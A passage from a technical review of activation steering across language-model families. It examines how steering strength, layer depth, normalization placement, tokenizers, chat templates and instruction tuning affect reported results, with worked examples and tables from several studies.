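The working strengths are for 50% depth, except for Qwen 2.5 72B, where only 75% depth worked. An eleventh model, Mistral 7B, never refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts. It also refused only 9% of harmful prompts without steering, so it may have had little refusal behaviour to trigger.

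Working strengths range from 0.1 to 0.8, but the true range could be narrower than eightfold because the tested strengths were far apart. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the prompts at 0.8, so a lower strength would probably have been enough for it to refuse half. But it refused fewer than half at 0.4, whereas Gemma 2 27B refused at least half at 0.1, so the models differ by a factor of at least four.

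Size does not explain these differences consistently. The working strength rises with size in Qwen 2.5, from 0.2 to 0.8. In Gemma 2, it is the same for the two smaller models and lowest for the largest. Researchers who each tested only one of these families could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether larger models need more steering.

The results for depth correspond more closely to model family. All three Qwen models were almost unaffected at 25% depth and reached 100% refusal at 75%. All three Llama models did much worse at 75% than at 50%. Testing only at 75% depth would make Llama 3.1 8B look almost impossible to steer and Qwen 2.5 7B very easy, but both reached 100% refusal at 50%. Layers at the same relative depth are therefore not equivalent across families, just as strengths are not equivalent after dividing by activation length.

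No single strength suits every model either. Averaged across the ten models, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 9% at a strength of 0.1 to 66% at 0.4 and 88% at 0.8, then fell to 74% at 1.2 as the text began to degenerate. A study that used 0.4 for every model would capture most of the effect in some and very little in others.

Relative strength can mislead partly because an activation's length includes everything in it, relevant or not. Suppose the first toy model's activation has a third entry that is always 100 and that later layers ignore. The activation is now (−6, 8, 100), with length 100.5. Steering with c = 0.5 adds a vector of length 50.25 in the flattery direction, which changes the first two entries from (−6, 8) to about (24, 48). The part of the activation that matters has length 10, so the added vector is about five times as long as that part, even though the reported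 relative strength is only 0.5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal relative strengths need not have equal effects on what a model does.

A researcher could instead compare the steering vector with the changes that normally occur in a model. For example, Shih and colleagues compared the length of their function vectors with the change that correct examples cause. This measure ignores constant parts of the activation, but it depends on which examples the researcher uses.

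Searching over relative strength can still bring the results for different families much closer together. Xenos and colleagues tried relative strengths (c) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the strongest expression of an emotion or personality trait they could get while keeping the text sufficiently fluent and on topic. The table shows average scores out of 100 without steering and with a difference-of-means vector.

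| Model | Emotion | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 → 58.6 | 66.9 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.7 → 61.9 | 67.7 → 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.2 → 78.9 | 60.7 → 77.2 |

Steering worked in all three models. Llama and Qwen gained almost equally, and Gemma gained more on both tests. This could be a real difference between families, but Xenos and colleagues used one fixed layer in each model, so a layer that happened to suit Gemma better would produce the same result.

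### Can strength change what a vector does?

The comparisons so far assume that increasing a steering vector's strength produces more of the same behaviour, at least until the text breaks down. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this can be false. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a model towards four different behaviours, one of them negative sentiment. The vector produces each behaviour at a different strength, without the other three.

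Increasing the strength of an added vector can change which behaviour it favours, because later layers do not respond in proportion to the vector's length. Some neurons respond only when their input passes a threshold. A short vector might activate neurons that favour one behaviour, and a longer one might activate others that cancel that effect and favour something else.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but their sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task. Adding two steering vectors therefore does not necessarily combine their effects.

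The main objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way. Nobody has shown that an ordinary difference-of-means vector for sycophancy turns into a vector for something else at a higher strength. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural than learned vectors, and that learned vectors often steer better. Some directions may still steer toward the same concept at every strength. The experiments show that reversals can occur in common language models, but not how often they occur with the vectors most researchers use.

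If the kind of effect an ordinary vector has can change with its strength, comparisons between families become harder to interpret. Suppose a vector makes one model more cautious at a relative strength of 0.2 but more verbose instead at 0.6, while a model from another family switches from caution to verbosity at 0.4. At a strength of 0.5, a test that measured only caution would record a success in the first family and a failure in the second, although both models become cautious at lower strengths and verbose at higher ones.

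## Do differences in normalization layers explain it?

Normalization affects what a steering vector does inside a model, but there is little evidence that it explains why steering works better in some families than in others. It is a plausible explanation because models respond differently even when steered at the same relative strength, and because Gemma, which often gives unusual results, has normalization layers in places where Llama and Qwen have none.

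### What RMSNorm does to a steered activation

Most current open models use RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization. As *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) defines it, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of entries, and then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight, or gain. If g is the vector of gains and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication,

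RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ (√d · h / ‖h‖).

Before the gains are applied, RMSNorm's output always has length √d. A sub-layer that reads the residual stream through RMSNorm therefore receives only the direction of the activation, so its input is the same for h as for 10h.

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector at right angles to h with relative strength c, so that h' = h + c‖h‖v̂ as before. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of h' is ‖h‖√(1 + c²). The cosine between h' and v̂, which is 0 at right angles and 1 in the same direction, is therefore

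c‖h‖ / (‖h‖√(1 + c²)) = c / √(1 + c²).

The cosine between h' and the original activation is 1/√(1 + c²), which falls as c rises.

| Relative strength c | Cosine with steering vector | Cosine with original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Raising the steering strength from 2 to 5 hardly increases the steering signal, but it removes more than half of what remains of the original signal. This may partly explain why stronger steering stops helping and starts to garble the text.

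In the toy model, the activation (−8, 6) has length 10 and is perpendicular to the flattery vector (3, 4). Their sum is (−5, 10), which RMSNorm without gains turns into about (−0.63, 1.26). If the activation and the vector are both ten times as long, the sum is (−50, 100) and RMSNorm gives the same output. If only the activation is ten times as long, the sum is (−77, 64), and its cosine with the flattery vector is 0.05.

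Even at the same c, a model whose normalization layers have small gains on the entries that make up a steering vector passes on less of the vector than a model with large gains on them.

Later layers can also dilute the vector. If they stretch the rest of the activation to four times its length and add nothing along the steering vector, the relative strength falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the cosine from 0.45 to 0.12. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) notes that in models that normalize only the input of each sub-layer, activations get longer with depth and later sub-layers write larger outputs. However, later sub-layers may also respond to the vector by adding more in the same direction, which can prevent dilution.

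### Three designs

Recent model families place RMSNorm in three different ways. In the table, F stands for an attention or feed-forward sub-layer.

| Normalization | New residual stream | Families | What F receives | What F can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | h + F(norm(h)) | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | direction of h | a limited amount, which depends on the input |
| Input and output | h + norm(F(norm(h))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | direction of h | a vector of nearly fixed length |
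| Output only | h + norm(F(h)) | OLMo 2 | direction and length of h | a vector of nearly fixed length |

Papers use the names for these designs inconsistently. *Transforming Rank* (2026) uses "post-norm" only for the original transformer, which normalized the whole residual stream after each addition. Other papers use it for Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, although neither model normalizes the residual stream this way. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, but the equations in the OLMo 2 developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), show that OLMo 2, unlike Gemma 2, does not normalize the sub-layer's input.

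If only its input is normalized, a sub-layer cannot cancel a very large steering vector. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) proves that a sub-layer's output has a maximum length in transformers of this type, because normalized inputs all lie within a fixed range. If that maximum is 20, the sub-layer could in principle cancel a vector of length 10 but not one of length 1,000. Below the maximum, the output can still grow or shrink in response to steering.

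Gemma normalizes each sub-layer's output, so the normalization gains largely determine the output's length. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes these gains in Gemma 2 as 1 + γ, where γ is learned. Steering can make a sub-layer in Llama write a much longer vector, but in Gemma it mostly changes the vector's direction.

In OLMo 2, the sub-layer receives the steered activation at its full length, and this can change the direction of its output. The feed-forward sub-layer contains a function, SiLU, that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost zero. It turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, but it turns 10 into about 10 and −10 into almost 0. Making the inputs ten times as large therefore changes the proportions between the outputs, and normalizing afterwards does not undo this. As a result, the same relative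 strength can have different effects on a short and a long activation, even if they point in the same direction. OLMo 2 also normalizes the vectors that attention uses to compare positions, which should limit the effect of length there.

In all three designs, what a sub-layer adds also shrinks with depth relative to the residual stream. *Transforming Rank* finds this whether the normalization is at the input or the output. The ratio stays constant only when the stream itself is normalized.

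### Do activation lengths vary more in Gemma?

If activation length varies from prompt to prompt, a fixed steering coefficient steers some prompts more strongly than others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured this variation in seven models, three-quarters of the way through the layers, on ten collections of text. The table shows the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean.

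| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7 | 99.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0 | 365.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 140.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 8.8 | 126.1 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8 | 149.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7 | 220.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2 | 478.8 | 11.0 |

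At the last prompt token, activation length varies about six times as much in Gemma as in any other model. If the mean length is 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 30, the ratio of the vector's length to the activation's is 0.63 for Gemma activations one standard deviation below the mean and 0.20 for those one standard deviation above it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the ratios are 0.33 and 0.28. A single coefficient could therefore work poorly in Gemma, and Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of coefficients for that model.

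But the ranking depends on which tokens are measured. Across all prompt tokens, Gemma varies the least of the seven. On generated tokens, which matter most when a researcher steers the model's reply, it varies somewhat more than the other instruction-tuned models but much less than the Llama base model.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's normalization causes the variation. They present this as a hypothesis in the main text but as the explanation in the appendix. They tested only one Gemma model and did not alter its normalization, so their results show a correlation at most.

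Results from a smaller Gemma model cast doubt on the hypothesis. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the same percentage at the last token of question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. From the fourth layer onwards, it was 5% to 13% in Gemma 2 2B, 2% to 8% in Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 15% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Aparin and Gaintseva had found 51% in Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA prompts. The two Gemma models share a normalization design, so the design alone cannot explain the gap between them. Some of the gap may be due to token position, since Dalili and colleagues measured at the end of the answer, while Aparin and Gaintseva measured at the end of the prompt.

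### Direction carries the concept, but length affects fluency

Large variation in activation length doesn't necessarily make a concept harder for a probe to detect. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on three versions of each activation: the original, the same activation scaled to length 1, and its length alone. Scaling the activations to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Probes that used only the length were between 45% and 58% accurate, which is close to guessing.

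Of the seven models, Gemma had the least accurate probes on all four datasets. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy was 72% in Gemma and at least 87% in every other model. If variation in the length of the activations had caused this, scaling them all to length 1 should have helped, but Gemma's accuracy was then 71%.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether an activation's length matters for steering. They rotated each activation until its cosine with the concept vector reached a target, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering, averaged across models.

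| Target cosine | Length × 0.9 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Making the activation 20% longer nearly halves perplexity at a target of 0.7, while steering success changes by only about one percentage point. But perplexity is still 83.5 times normal, which is far too high for usable text. At a target of 0.3, where steering does much less damage, length makes almost no difference.

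Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with RMSNorm in Llama and Qwen, which gives the next sub-layer exactly the same input at every length. More likely, length affects how much the later sub-layers can rotate the activation. If a sub-layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles, it rotates an activation of length 10 by 11.3 degrees and one of length 12 by 9.5 degrees. It is still unclear why smaller rotations should improve fluency. The table averages all seven models, so it doesn't show whether length matters more in Gemma.

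### A direct test of input normalization

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides more direct evidence that normalization can limit steering. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained steering vectors worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. To find out why, the researchers trained new vectors for each point between the feed-forward sub-layers of layers 24 and 25. Performance largely recovered when they added the vector after layer 25's input normalization instead of before it.

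The problem in this experiment occurs within one model, so differences in training data cannot explain it. The neighbouring layers also have input normalization, yet steering works well there, so the obstacle must depend on something more specific, such as the gains or the typical activation at that point. The result shows that input normalization can weaken a vector, but it does not show that families with this design are harder to steer.

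### Outsized activations at the first position

The large variation across all prompt tokens comes mostly from the start of the prompt. In many models, the first token's activation is far longer than the rest. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared its length with that of activations at other positions in 16 models. The highest ratio at any layer was 310 in Llama 3.1 8B, 203 in Mistral 7B, 11 in Gemma 3 12B, between 3 and 6 in the Qwen 3.5 models, and between 1.5 and 3 in OLMo 2.

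Setting the steering strength from the average activation length can make steering much stronger than intended if one token has a very long activation. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the first with an activation of length 3,100 and the others with length 10. The average is about 41, so a steering vector with half the average length is about twice as long as an ordinary activation. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, its cosine with the steered activation is 0.89 instead of the intended 0.45. Using the median or leaving out the first position avoids this.

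The low ratios in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 suggest that output normalization limits the size of the first activation, and a controlled experiment by Gahtan and colleagues supports this. They trained 270-million-parameter versions of Gemma 3 from scratch with and without output normalization. After a short training run, the average ratio was 1.5 with it and 5.5 without it. The versions differed only in this respect, so the normalization probably caused the lower ratio. But if Qwen 3.5 normalizes only inputs, as Qwen 2.5 does, then output normalization is not the only way to get a low ratio.

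Gahtan and colleagues measured how much activations differ from layer to layer. They compared each model's score with the value it would have if every layer added an equally large update in a new direction. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below this reference value, while Gemma 3 12B scored 17% above it. When they scaled every token's activation to length 1 before averaging, Gemma scored 34% below the reference, much like the others, so it had stood out because of the length of its activations.

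Gahtan and colleagues then removed the output normalization from trained Gemma 3 models, and the unusually high scores disappeared. They conclude that output normalization is not the source of those scores, but the scores would also be expected to disappear if it were. The test can't settle the question, because removing layers that a trained model depends on disturbs everything after them. Their other experiments are more informative. Neither an untrained Gemma 3 4B nor the small trained models had an unusual score, with or without output normalization. Output normalization alone is therefore not enough to produce Gemma's high score, which may also depend on model size or longer training.

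### When the same code measures different things

Gemma's extra normalization can also create false differences between families. Vicidomini recorded what each sub-layer adds to the residual stream and checked whether the contributions summed to the total change. Recording each sub-layer's output worked for Qwen and Llama. In Gemma 2, the same code gave a median error of 94% because the output passes through another RMSNorm before it reaches the stream. Recording the output after that RMSNorm reduced the error to almost zero.

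The names in the models' code make this mistake easy. In Llama and Qwen, "post_attention_layernorm" normalizes the input to the feed-forward sub-layer, but in Gemma 2 it normalizes attention's output. If a researcher builds a function vector from the raw outputs of Gemma 2's attention heads and adds it to the residual stream, the vector skips a rescaling step that those outputs normally go through. This is one possible reason for Gemma 2's mixed results with function vectors.

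Vicidomini also worked out how output normalization can contribute to the difference between a true and a false sentence. Let P be the feed-forward output's projection onto the truth direction, including the gains, and let s be the factor by which the normalization rescales it. The contribution to the residual stream is sP, and the difference between the two sentences is

(average s) × (difference in P) + (difference in s) × (average P).

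Suppose P is 6 and s is 0.5 for the true sentence, while P is 4 and s is 0.25 for the false one. The contributions are 3 and 1, so they differ by 2. Of that difference, 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 comes from what the sub-layer computed, and 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 comes from the rescaling. In Llama and Qwen, the second part is always zero. The equation is exact, but we cannot use it alone to determine how large the second part usually is in Gemma.

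The scale of activations can also exaggerate differences between families. At the layer where true and false sentences are easiest to tell apart, the feed-forward sub-layer separates them by 3.84 units in Gemma 2 2B and 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B, a ratio of more than 40. After dividing by the spread of the values, Vicidomini gets 0.94 and 0.49, a ratio of about two. In all 14 models, attention's contribution separates true from false sentences better than the feed-forward one, regardless of where the normalization is.

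### Does steering follow the design?

The placement of normalization probably doesn't explain most of the variation, because families with the same design often respond differently to steering. Llama and Qwen 2.5 both normalize only inputs, but Armstrong and colleagues found in their refusal experiments that steering worked best at different depths in the two families. They also found that the Gemma 2 models did not all need the same steering strength. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural pattern across 14 families.

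The placement of normalization layers could still matter for particular methods or layers. Comparing OLMo 2 with its predecessor would not isolate the effect of placement, because the developers also changed the type of normalization, the attention mechanism and the starting weights. A better test would be to train the small Gemma variants for much longer, until they had behaviours worth steering. Researchers could then derive new vectors for each variant and search over layers and relative steering strengths. Gahtan and colleagues have shown that such models can be built, but they only measured activations and did not test steering.

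## Do tokenizers and chat templates explain it?

Tokenizers and chat templates explain some of the variation between model families, mostly because they change what researchers measure. The same score can mean different things in two models, and a vector taken at the last prompt token can depend on the template. There is much less evidence that a tokenizer makes a model harder to steer or probe.

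### When a tokenizer splits the answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the logit lens can predict where steering will work, using prompts with one-token answers. For example, the model answers "2 + 5 = " correctly if its most likely next token is "7".

Mistral 7B's tokenizer encodes a digit as two tokens, a space marker and then the digit, but it encodes "France" or "cold" as one token. Billa's code used the first token of the encoded answer as the target, so on arithmetic prompts the target was the space marker. A model that predicted "7" would have been marked wrong even if 7 was the answer, and a vector that made "9" much more likely would have seemed to have no effect. After Billa changed Mistral's target to the last token, the model answered 64.5% of the arithmetic prompts correctly, about the same as Gemma 2 2B's 65.7%.

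The last-token rule would fail on other words, such as "mammal" and "inedible", which Pythia's tokenizer splits into several tokens. Suppose one model splits "mammal" into "mam" and "mal", another keeps it whole, and steering raises the probability of the whole word from 0.1 to 0.6 in both.

| What the study scores as the next token | Model that keeps "mammal" whole | Model that splits it |
|---|---|---|
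| Last piece of the answer | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0 → 0 |
| First piece of the answer | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.6 |

Under the first rule, the second model scores zero, although steering worked equally well in both models. The second rule works here, but it fails on Mistral's digits, and "mam" could also be the start of "mammoth". Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces gives the word's probability only if the model would write the word in those pieces. Mistral evidently predicts the digit without the marker, so multiplying would also have given the wrong answer there.

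Billa dropped two of 25 concept pairs, mammal/bird and edible/inedible, from the Pythia tests. In Gemma 2 2B, mammal/bird was one of the pairs that responded best to steering. Leaving out two pairs changes an average over 25 only slightly, but the losses grow as a study adds models. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compared models on the strings that all their vocabularies shared. Adding one model with a mostly different vocabulary reduced the shared set from 3,471 strings to 152.

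Billa suggests other ways to score longer answers, such as adding up the probabilities of all tokens consistent with the answer, but leaves systematic tests to future work.

### The last token is not the same token

Chat templates differ in what they put between the user's request and the model's reply. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Qwen's template adds a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Gemma's follows the same pattern but uses the word "model" instead of "assistant". Llama 2's adds only a tag that closes the instruction. A researcher who takes activations at the last token before the reply is therefore taking them at a line break in Qwen and Gemma, but at the end of the instruction tag in Llama 2.

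*COSMIC* (2025) explains that researchers use the template tokens after the request because they capture less of the request's own content and because the model is preparing its first word there.

The choice of template token can matter a great deal. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts. It computed each vector from prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. It kept the prompts and method fixed and changed only the template token at which it took the activations. The table shows the percentage of concepts steered successfully for each token, in the order the tokens appear.

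| Concepts | Marker that opens the header | "assistant" | Marker that closes the header | Line break (last token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Love of a place | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 |

Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards fears seems almost impossible at the last token, but it works for three-quarters of fears three tokens earlier. No position is best for every kind of concept, since the marker that works best for fears works worst for moods. Davarmanesh and colleagues report a similar trend for four other ways of computing the steering vector, including difference of means.

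They raised the average to 78.2% by choosing, at each layer, the token that attended most to the added instruction. This rule adapts to the concept and could adapt to a different template. The table covers one model, so it shows how large the effect of position can be but not how much that effect varies between families.

The best position can also change during post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected the best layer and position for computing a refusal direction in several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was always 11, but the best position was the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end after supervised fine-tuning, and the last in the instruction-tuned model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the best position was the last token in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Using the last token for every model would therefore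 put the Llama base model at a disadvantage, though the best positions alone do not show how large it would be.

Selecting a token by a fixed index can miss the intended text. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that this often captured padding or the end-of-sequence token. The researchers instead located the closing parenthesis of the selected answer separately for each model. Without that correction, a model family could seem to lack a direction because the study had measured the wrong token.

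Another option is to average over the model's whole response, which makes the result less dependent on the template. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), vectors from all response tokens steered more strongly than vectors from only the first, middle or last five tokens. The comparison used a single steering weight, so it does not show whether a different weight would close the gap.

Results also depend on which tokens a researcher adds the vector to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares adding it to all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, or all tokens. The choice changed the effective strength of steering and the point where the text became unstable, so the researchers set a separate maximum strength for each combination of model and position.

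### System prompts

Some chat templates lack a part that others have. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models contradictory instructions, one in the system prompt, where developers usually put their instructions, and one in the user's message. It measured how often each model followed the system instruction, then subtracted how often the model favoured the same instruction when both were in the user's message.

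The difference was +0.45 in Gemma 4 31B and −0.29 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only +0.02 in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3's template has no system role and merges the system prompt into the user's turn, so the model received nearly the same prompt in both conditions. The missing role may plausibly explain the near-zero result, but Gemma 4 E2B also scored near zero (−0.03), and the researchers do not attribute that to its template. An experiment that uses system prompts to build contrasting examples would still test something different in Gemma 3 than in Llama.

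Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes to predict which instruction would win. In Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, probes worked at the position where they were trained. But accuracy was 0.47 to 0.53, about the same as guessing, for probes trained at the last token of the system prompt and tested elsewhere, or the reverse. At that token, the model has not yet processed the user's message, so a probe there probably relies on different information, such as which kinds of instruction usually win.

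Changing the prompt does less damage to steering vectors. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a single behaviour or belief, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They then added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering usually worked well on the same datasets with the new prompts as with the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, steering was weaker with the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. This only hints that some families are more sensitive to prompt changes, because the study tested one model per family and the models differed in size.

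### Steering towards a letter

Tan and colleagues also found that the format of the answer can affect steering. Their questions had two options, labelled A and B, which in many cases were "Yes" and "No". They randomized whether A or B matched the behaviour so that the vector would not just encode a letter. They measured steerability, or how much each unit of steering strength raises the score of the matching option relative to the other.

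Models were still easier to steer towards some options than others. "Yes" was generally easier than "No", but whether A or B was easier depended on the dataset. Steering towards accepting a new, neutral goal worked better when the matching answer was B, and steering towards awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. These preferences explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

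Balancing the test set can stop this bias from distorting the average, but it does not remove the bias. Suppose steerability is 3 when the matching answer is B and −1 when it is A. In a balanced set, the average is 1, which is the vector's effect on the behaviour. Half the difference is 2, so the vector's effect on choosing the letter B is twice as large. If B were the matching answer in 80% of the questions, the reported steerability would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Two studies of different families could therefore report different steerability only because their questions had different proportions of B answers.

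Option bias probably does not explain most of the variation between models in these experiments. Across four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the rank correlation between datasets' steerability in any two models was between 0.75 and 0.93. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets. It would still be 1 if one model responded half as strongly as another to every behaviour. The amount of variation between questions was less consistent across models, with a correlation of 0.47 between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Tan and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how much their concept directions include irrelevant factors such as option letters.

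*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a related problem. Steering on every logic task at a strength of 1.5 or more made entailment performance collapse, while steering only on contradiction tasks had no side effects on the original benchmark. A vector that simply favoured the answer "contradiction" would produce this pattern without improving the model's reasoning.

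Scoring written answers avoids option letters but can introduce other errors. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used automatic checks to see which instruction Llama 3.1 8B had followed. One steering setting appeared to succeed 27.6% of the time, although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. A check for the present tense also accepted the future tense, because it mainly tested for past-tense verbs. With broken text excluded, the best vector raised the success rate from 13.2% to 53.0%.

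### Can a tokenizer change the representation itself?

A tokenizer can also affect what a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, using a tokenizer that gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. In one version of the task, the numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens, while in the other, every number and sum fit in one token.

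They then trained probes on the input vectors for number tokens to recover each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The probes were almost perfect in the models trained on long numbers and close to chance in those trained on short ones.

The reason is that long addition forces the model to work with remainders. To add 45,678 and 1,500, the model processes the first number as the tokens 45 and 678, and the second as 1 and 500. The last tokens sum to 1,178, so the model has to carry 1 and write 178, which is the remainder after division by 1,000. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, learning to compute this remainder also favours representations that track remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The model doesn't need remainders when every sum is below 1,000.

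The task changed along with the tokenizer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. The training data for the models with short numbers repeated about 500,000 different pairs of numbers roughly 1,000 times each, and some of these models never learned to generalize. A cleaner comparison would train models on the same sums with two tokenizers, one that keeps three-digit numbers whole and one that splits them.

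Comparisons of released models don't cleanly isolate the tokenizer's effect either. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* covers 19 models in seven tokenizer groups and finds that family is a better predictor than tokenizer of how much models agree, but acknowledges that this does not rule out a tokenizer effect.

No study seems to have compared steering or probing in language models that differ only in their tokenizer, but suitable models exist. *TokSuite* (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture and training settings and a shared initialization, but different tokenizers. *TokEval* (2026) released 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizer configurations. Other researchers have used similar models to study prediction and benchmark performance. The title of one such paper, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language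 Model Performance* (2026), is a reason to doubt that vocabulary size alone explains differences in steering.

The missing experiment would compute a new steering vector for each of these models and search over layers, token positions and relative strengths. It would include words that every tokenizer keeps whole and words that only some of them split. Researchers would score each answer by its first token and again by the generated text. If the models differed only on the first-token score, the tokenizer would be affecting the measurement. If they still differed on the generated text, and by more than two training runs with the same tokenizer do, the tokenizer would probably be affecting the representation or how the model uses it.

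The amount of training text would remain a confound. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained on equal numbers of tokens can see unequal amounts of text. For example, 100 billion tokens contain 400 billion bytes if the tokenizer averages four bytes per token, but 300 billion if it averages three. *TokSuite* also includes four models trained on the same amount of text, which could be used to test whether this matters for steering.

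Testing chat templates would take less compute than testing tokenizers. Researchers could fine-tune one base model twice on the same conversations, changing only the template, and compare the two versions both at the last token and at each version's best token position.

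## Do instruction tuning and safety tuning explain it?

Post-training changes how models respond to steering, but it probably explains only part of the variation between families. For example, it changes the refusal direction much more than the truthfulness direction. Xu makes the boldest claim about families, that a model's response to steering depends on how much instruction data it has seen, both in pretraining and afterwards.

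### An analogy vector in seven pairs of models

Xu compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Xu built the steering vector from pairs of prompts about 600 concepts, such as how bar codes work. One prompt in each pair asked for a technical explanation and the other for an analogy, and the vector was the difference of means between the two sets. Xu then added the vector while asking the models for technical explanations, searching over every layer.

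Qwen 2.5 72B scored each answer from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and whether it addressed the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

The raw vector partly encoded the word "Imagine". About 10% of its length in Gemma and 8% in Llama lay along that word's output direction. At a multiplier of 2, the word's count rose to between 37 and 40 in Gemma's text but only to 4 in Llama's. Xu removed this component before the main experiments.

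The table shows the best score for each steered model and how much steering improved the tuned version. The last two columns give the cosine between the base and tuned vectors, first for the most similar pair of layers and then at the tuned model's best steering layer.

| Model | Base, steered | Tuned, steered | Gain in tuned model | Highest cosine | Same-layer cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | +0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
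| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | +0.71 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | +0.80 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | +0.38 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | +0.81 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | +0.31 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

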